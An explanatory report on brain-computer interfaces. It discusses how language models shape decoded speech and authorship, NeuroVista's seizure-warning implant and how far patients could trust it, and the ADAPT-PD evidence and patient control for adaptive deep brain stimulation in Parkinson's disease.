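In tests, participants using the system conveyed their meaning nearly three times as fast as with a speller that predicted words from a dictionary, and nearly twice as fast when they had to spell out exact text. The larger gain thus depends on accepting a paraphrase. That hardly matters for a request for water, but it matters more in an apology or a joke, or when the user wants to be rude.

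MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 that Brad Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, controlled a cursor with a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He used Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to draft replies to questions on the social network X. Smith told the magazine that he had used AI to draft them and was responsible for the content. He also described software that suggested things for him to say in conversation. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose its suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

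The friend presumably took the joke as Smith's. Smith did choose it, much as a politician chooses a line from a speechwriter, and his implant made no decoding error. Grok worked from text, so the same question of authorship would arise if he had used an eye tracker.

Drafting is in one way more transparent than decoding. Smith knew that the carrots were not his idea. The user who says "Walter" and gets "water" may not notice that a language model was involved, especially if he is watching the listener's face instead of the screen. So a user can consent more clearly to a drafted message even when it contains fewer of his own words.

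That consent is weaker when the alternative is very slow. Someone who types six words a minute and sees three ready-made replies may pick the nearest one because writing their own would take two minutes, and by then the conversation would have moved on. Over months, friends might come to think the user is wittier or more polite than the user really is. For this reason, Khajehnejad and colleagues want systems to keep the user's vocabulary and tone.

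If the software can also send messages or buy things, it could act on a wrong guess. It should show the user exactly what it is about to do, including the recipient or the price, and wait for confirmation.

### Marking the machine's words

Khajehnejad and colleagues write that systems that paraphrase or predict continuations should be described as "co-expression, not literal transcription". They want interfaces to distinguish content supported by brain signals from content the model inferred, show confidence, and let users undo changes quickly and limit how much the model completes. They also propose keeping the brain evidence, the language model and the rule for when to output a word as separate parts of the software, so engineers can check what each contributed.

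This separation would let the system warn the user when the two sources disagree strongly, as they do in the example of Walter. The combined odds of 5 to 1 give "water" a probability of 83 per cent, which may not look worth checking. The screen could underline "water" and put "Walter" beside it, so that the user could correct it with one glance.

Marking every word the language model influenced would be useless, because it influences nearly all of them. By the rough calculation for Willett and colleagues' decoder, about a third of words were correct only because of the language model, and a user who saw that many words underlined would soon stop looking at the marks. It would be more useful to mark a word only where the sources disagree and the alternative would change the meaning, as with a name, a number or "not".

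Evidence from ordinary speech recognition suggests that confidence marks alone may not help users much. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that confidence scores missed many errors, flagged many correct words, and did not help people correct transcripts more efficiently. Those people had to compare the transcript with a recording, whereas a BCI user already knows what the sentence should say and so may need less help finding errors and more help fixing them.

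Designers also have to decide who sees the marks. The user needs them, but a listener who sees half of someone's words in grey might start to doubt everything they say. People don't normally label the words autocorrect supplied in their text messages. For a will or consent to surgery, it would be reasonable to confirm each important statement separately and keep a record of the alternatives. That record would include things the user chose not to say, so the user should control who can read it.

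Undoing a change works well for text that nobody has read yet, but it can't take back speech. In Card and colleagues' system, the synthetic voice speaks only after the sentence is complete, and only if the man wants it to. Streaming systems produce sound while the user is still trying to speak, with a median delay of 1.12 seconds in one system reported by He and colleagues. Streaming feels more like talking, but a listener may hear a wrong word before the language model has the context to correct it.

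Another option is to decode sound directly, without choosing words from a list. Wairagkar and colleagues built such a system for a participant with ALS, who could also raise his intonation to ask a question or stress a word. According to Khajehnejad and colleagues, the speech matched the right transcript 94.3 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean the speech was 94 per cent intelligible, because picking the right transcript from a set is easier than understanding speech without one. But when the speech is unclear, the listener at least knows to ask again.

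### What checking costs

All these safeguards take time that many users may prefer to spend talking. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, note that confirming a message prevents unwanted utterances but interrupts the exchange. People usually leave gaps of only a few hundred milliseconds between turns. Card and colleagues' newer decoder already took a median of 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, and the language model accounted for about nine-tenths of that.

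A simple confirmation step slows short sentences proportionally more than long ones. At 56 words a minute, an average sentence takes about 11 seconds, so looking at a button for one second to confirm it adds less than a tenth to the time. For a three-word reply, the same second adds nearly a third. The decoder is also more likely to get short replies wrong.

Users' choices give some support to the argument for speed. The man in Card and colleagues' study switched to silent speech because it was less tiring, although it was less accurate in tests, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. He left about a quarter of his sentences only mostly correct. Smith let a chatbot write for him in public. Both men had previously communicated much more slowly, and the man in Card and colleagues' study had depended on other people to interpret his speech before he received the implant.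 Those interpreters must have guessed too, so the language model's output should be compared with their guesses, not with unaided speech.

But the same man blamed most of his completely wrong sentences on his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Someone can be content with a rough sentence about dinner and still insist on the right word in a work email. He and his colleagues therefore suggest designs with confirmation and a simpler vocabulary for when reliability matters most, and designs with quick, expressive speech for conversation. One device could offer both, so the user might let sentences through unchecked while chatting and switch to a slower mode to talk to a doctor. A fixed phrase, "That's not what I meant", could be available at all times.

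## Can people trust an implant that warns or stimulates on its own judgement?

Some people come to trust such an implant completely, but they have little evidence to base that trust on. Users can see when a robot arm reaches for the wrong cup or a screen shows the wrong word. But when an implant estimates the risk of a seizure or changes the current in their brain, they can check its decision only against their own symptoms, which have many other causes.

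### How NeuroVista's warning lights worked

People whose epilepsy resists drugs may spend less than 1 per cent of their time having seizures and much of the rest worrying about the next one. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a NeuroVista implant that was meant to warn them of seizures. It had 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain, wired to a unit below the collarbone that sent the signals to a hand-held device. The device beeped and showed a red light for high risk, white for moderate and blue for low.

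DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019) explain in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* how the system they helped develop chose the light. Applying six filters and three kinds of analysis to 16 channels gave 288 possible measures of brain activity. After recording each patient's seizures, engineers picked the 16 measures that best distinguished the run-up to a seizure from other times. A classifier combined these into a running estimate of risk.

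Before a patient received any warnings, the red light had to catch more than 65 per cent of the seizures in their recordings and do better than chance. The comparison with chance matters because a light that was always red would catch every seizure.

Surgeons implanted the system in 15 people. The algorithm passed the test for 11 of them, and ten completed four months of warnings. On average, the red light was on for 23 per cent of the time, or about five and a half hours a day, and 66 per cent of seizures began while it was on. If the light had come on at random for the same total time, about 23 per cent of seizures would have begun while it was on. The average warning time was 114 minutes, which is long enough to take a drug or put off a bath.

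The results varied enormously between patients:

| Patient | Seizures during the warning phase | Share that began under a red light | Time red | Time blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 100% | 3% | 88% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 | 21 | 71% | 41% | No blue light |
| 10 | 109 | 54% | 17% | No blue light |
| 9 | 49 | 18% | 11% | 48% |

Patient 14's light was red for only 3 per cent of the time and caught all three of her seizures, which is far too good to be luck. But three seizures are too few to show that the light was nearly perfect, because one that caught only half of all seizures would still catch three in a row one time in eight.

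Patient 9 had slightly fewer seizures per hour under the red light than under the white, so the red light was worse than useless as a warning. Her blue light was much better, with an accuracy of 98 per cent by the trial's measure, so she would have done well to trust the blue light and ignore the red.

Passing the test beforehand did not guarantee later performance. Once the warnings began, six of the ten red lights caught less than 65 per cent of seizures. DiLorenzo and colleagues report that many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months, so an accuracy figure given to a patient at the start could soon have become outdated.

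### Why users couldn't check the warnings

Most warnings are not followed by a seizure, even when the system works well. DiLorenzo and colleagues show two stretches of data, 33 days in all, in which every seizure happened while the warning light was red. There were 14 red periods and only five seizures. The other nine warnings weren't necessarily mistakes, since a high risk of a seizure doesn't mean one will happen. A patient who takes a sedative when the light turns red can't know whether the drug prevented a seizure or none was coming.

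Patients were also unreliable at reporting their own seizures. One had estimated about seven a month when she enrolled, but the implant recorded about 127. Many happened at night without her knowing, which probably explained her daytime drowsiness. A patient like her could easily dismiss a warning as a false alarm and then have the seizure in her sleep.

So the usual way of learning how far to trust a machine, watching it succeed and fail, worked badly here. The implant kept a better record of the seizures than the patient did. It would have made sense to show patients that record regularly, including how many seizures began while each light was on.

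### From "it became me" to "always red"

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the users. Four said the device had given them more confidence. One felt able to "push on", which for him included playing cricket. Another said she could now bake and bathe safely, make decisions without worrying, and do anything she wanted. She had found the device alien at first, but said "it became me".

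Whether it is safe to bathe when the light isn't red depends on the patient's device. For Patient 15 in the table, nearly three in ten seizures began when the light was white, and he had no blue light to mark the safest times. Gilbert and colleagues did not compare what people said with how accurate their devices were, so we can't tell from the interviews whose confidence was justified.

A fifth user ignored the signals and "kept on doing my own thing". Whether that was sensible depends on how well the device worked.

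The sixth patient had coped with epilepsy since she was sixteen partly by pretending that it didn't exist, and the device made that impossible. She said it was "always beeping and always red" and made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do. She felt sick and different from other people all the time, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. She became very depressed, as she had been in the past.

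"Always" may be an exaggeration, because none of the ten people who completed the four months had a red light for more than 41 per cent of the time, though that is still nearly ten hours a day. Her distress doesn't show that the warnings were wrong, because accurate warnings could have upset her just as much.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that it may be permissible to refuse such implants to people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image, at least until more is known. They point out that an experimental device isn't a treatment, so excluding someone from a trial doesn't deny them care. That argument doesn't apply to an approved device, and one unhappy patient is weak evidence for predicting who else will suffer. A less drastic step would be to let users silence the beep, or see only the blue light, and check in the first few weeks whether that helps.

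### When the implant has to come out

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one participant over six years. She felt more capable of acting while she had the implant, and reported lasting trauma after surgeons removed it. Gilbert and colleagues describe her as "robbed" of abilities the device had given her, and ask whether the removal infringed her rights.

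She appears to be Rita Leggett, whom the New Yorker profiled in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). "We were calibrated together," she told the magazine. "We became one." NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending about 70 million dollars. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could, but no company would have been left to help if a lead broke or the battery failed.

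Leggett had about three years to test her trust in the implant. But judging its accuracy well would not have shown her that its maker was about to fail. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's advice to ask about plans for after a trial addresses this risk.

### A stimulator that sets its own current

NeuroVista's implant left the response to the patient. In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation*, Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook (2018) call this keeping the patient in the "decisional loop" and note that a future implant could instead release a drug automatically. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease already works without a decision from the patient.

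Ordinary deep brain stimulation sends a steady current through electrodes deep in the brain. It eases stiffness, slowness and tremor, but symptoms still vary through the day as medication takes effect and wears off. The adaptive version uses the same electrodes to record nearby brain activity, mostly in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles a second). Strong beta activity tends to go with slow, stiff movement, and it weakens when drugs or stimulation are working.

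Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, describe two ways of using this signal to control the current. With a single threshold, the device responds rapidly to short bursts of beta activity. With two thresholds, it adjusts over minutes to keep the activity within a range, raising the current when beta is too strong and lowering it when beta is weak. In both modes, the clinician sets the thresholds and the current's upper and lower limits.

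Suppose the limits are 2 and 3.5 milliamps, the current is 3, and the device changes it by 0.1 milliamps a minute. If the beta reading stays below the lower threshold for ten minutes, the current drops to its minimum. That is right if the patient's tablets have just started to work, but the rule would also lower the current, wrongly, if the signal had faded for some other reason while the symptoms were getting worse. The decoder in an earlier invented example had a similar flaw, giving its most confident answer when an electrode came loose.

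Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the beta signal and wrongly trigger or suppress stimulation. They consider current devices' built-in safeguards insufficient against movement.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Participants kept diaries of their "good" hours, when their symptoms were controlled and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. The trial would succeed if at least half of them did not lose too much good time after switching to adaptive stimulation. Of the participants, 91 per cent met that standard with two thresholds and 79 per cent with one.

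The standard was low. After the trial had begun, the researchers settled on defining success as a loss of less than two good hours a day, so someone who went from 12 good hours to 10 hours and 10 minutes would count as a success. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview by the company that makes the device, reports an average gain of 1.3 good hours a day with two thresholds and 0.6 with one. But individual results varied widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues counted 22 people who did better with two thresholds than on continuous stimulation and 13 who did worse.

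Of the 45 people who completed the adjustment period, 44 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Medtronic presents this as 98 per cent preferring it, but 23 others had dropped out earlier, mostly because they did not meet the screening criteria or had personal reasons. Participants also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and Medtronic acknowledges the trial can't show that adaptive stimulation is better.

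Participants' preferences had surprisingly little to do with their diaries. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, about 45 per cent of participants preferred adaptive stimulation although it gave them fewer good hours. It may have made their days more predictable, which a count of good hours would not show, or they may have expected the newer technology to be better. In either case, a patient's decision to keep the device on is weak evidence that it is controlling their symptoms well.

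The US Food and Drug Administration approved the system on 20 February 2025, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). Medtronic (2025) called it the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever.

Evidence since then is encouraging but comes from very small groups. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) compared two weeks of each kind of stimulation in eight people using the commercial system. Well-being improved across the group, and six stayed on the adaptive setting, though only three improved significantly as individuals. These participants, too, knew which setting they were on.

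In June 2026, 张 reported on an experimental system from the University of California, San Francisco, that adjusts the current with each step. In a blinded test, its five users fell less often when it was active. The blinding makes this better evidence of a real effect than participants' preferences in the larger trial, despite the tiny number of users.

### What a patient can notice and change

In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a blogger with Parkinson's disease who had long championed the technology describes what happened when the adjustment went wrong. For several weeks, his device kept dropping to its minimum current because it wasn't detecting a strong enough beta signal. That level suited him during sleep but not during an active day. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech, froze more often while walking, and fell a few times.

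With continuous stimulation he could make small adjustments himself, but the adaptive mode didn't allow this, so every change meant an appointment. He eventually switched back, which was easy to do, though he felt guilty about the hours his doctors had spent on the settings. One patient's post can't show how common the problem is. In a note on the post, a neurologist says that adaptive systems can use more than beta activity.

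His case shows how late a patient may find out. Slower walking could mean that the current has dropped, that a tablet is wearing off, that he slept badly or that the disease has progressed. With a constant current, he could at least have ruled out a change in stimulation.

Patients differ in how much control they want. In 2016, Klein, Goering and colleagues asked people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about this. Their main concerns included having control over what a self-adjusting device did and whether their feelings would still be authentically their own. The concern about authenticity may be more pressing for someone whose stimulator is meant to change their mood than for someone who wants to walk better.

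### Should the device work silently?

The argument for having an implant act silently is that people get one so that they can think about other things. Practical Neurology's *FDA Approves Deep Brain Stimulation Systems for Parkinson Disease* (2025) lists less manual intervention among the benefits of the adaptive system. Nobody could approve adjustments that happen within a fraction of a second, and a message about each one would be unbearable. Constant news about one's own brain can also do harm, as it did to the woman whose light was "always red".

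These are good reasons not to interrupt people, but they aren't reasons against keeping a record for those who want to look. A simple daily chart could show the current and how long it had stayed at its minimum. The blogger's doctors might then have spotted the problem before he fell. Patients who would rather not see the chart could leave it to the clinic. A record would also help when someone behaves out of character and others ask whether the person or the device was responsible. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) discusses this question.

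There is a good case for letting patients make small changes too. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite recent studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators by rating how they felt. A patient could adjust the settings within the clinician's limits and have a button that returns the device to a familiar constant current. Such a button is safer than an off switch, which could bring their symptoms back.

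However, a veto works only if the patient suspects the device, and stimulation can affect the judgement they need to suspect it. In *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, Gilbert quotes a case that Bejjani and colleagues published in 1999. During stimulation, a woman with Parkinson's disease suddenly began to cry and said that she no longer wished to live. When the doctors asked whether she was in pain, she answered, "No, I'm fed up with life, I've had enough." Her despair lifted within about 90 seconds after they turned off the current.

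She attributed her feelings to her life rather than to the electrode, so at home she would have had no reason to press a button. Her case was extreme, and doctors running a test, rather than a device, had set the current. Clinicians can reduce the risk with an adaptive device by checking a patient's mood at both the lowest and highest currents before sending them home. But a single visit won't reveal a change that builds up over weeks. To guard against such a change, the patient could agree in advance to let a partner or friend see the record and ask the clinic to return the device to its constant setting.
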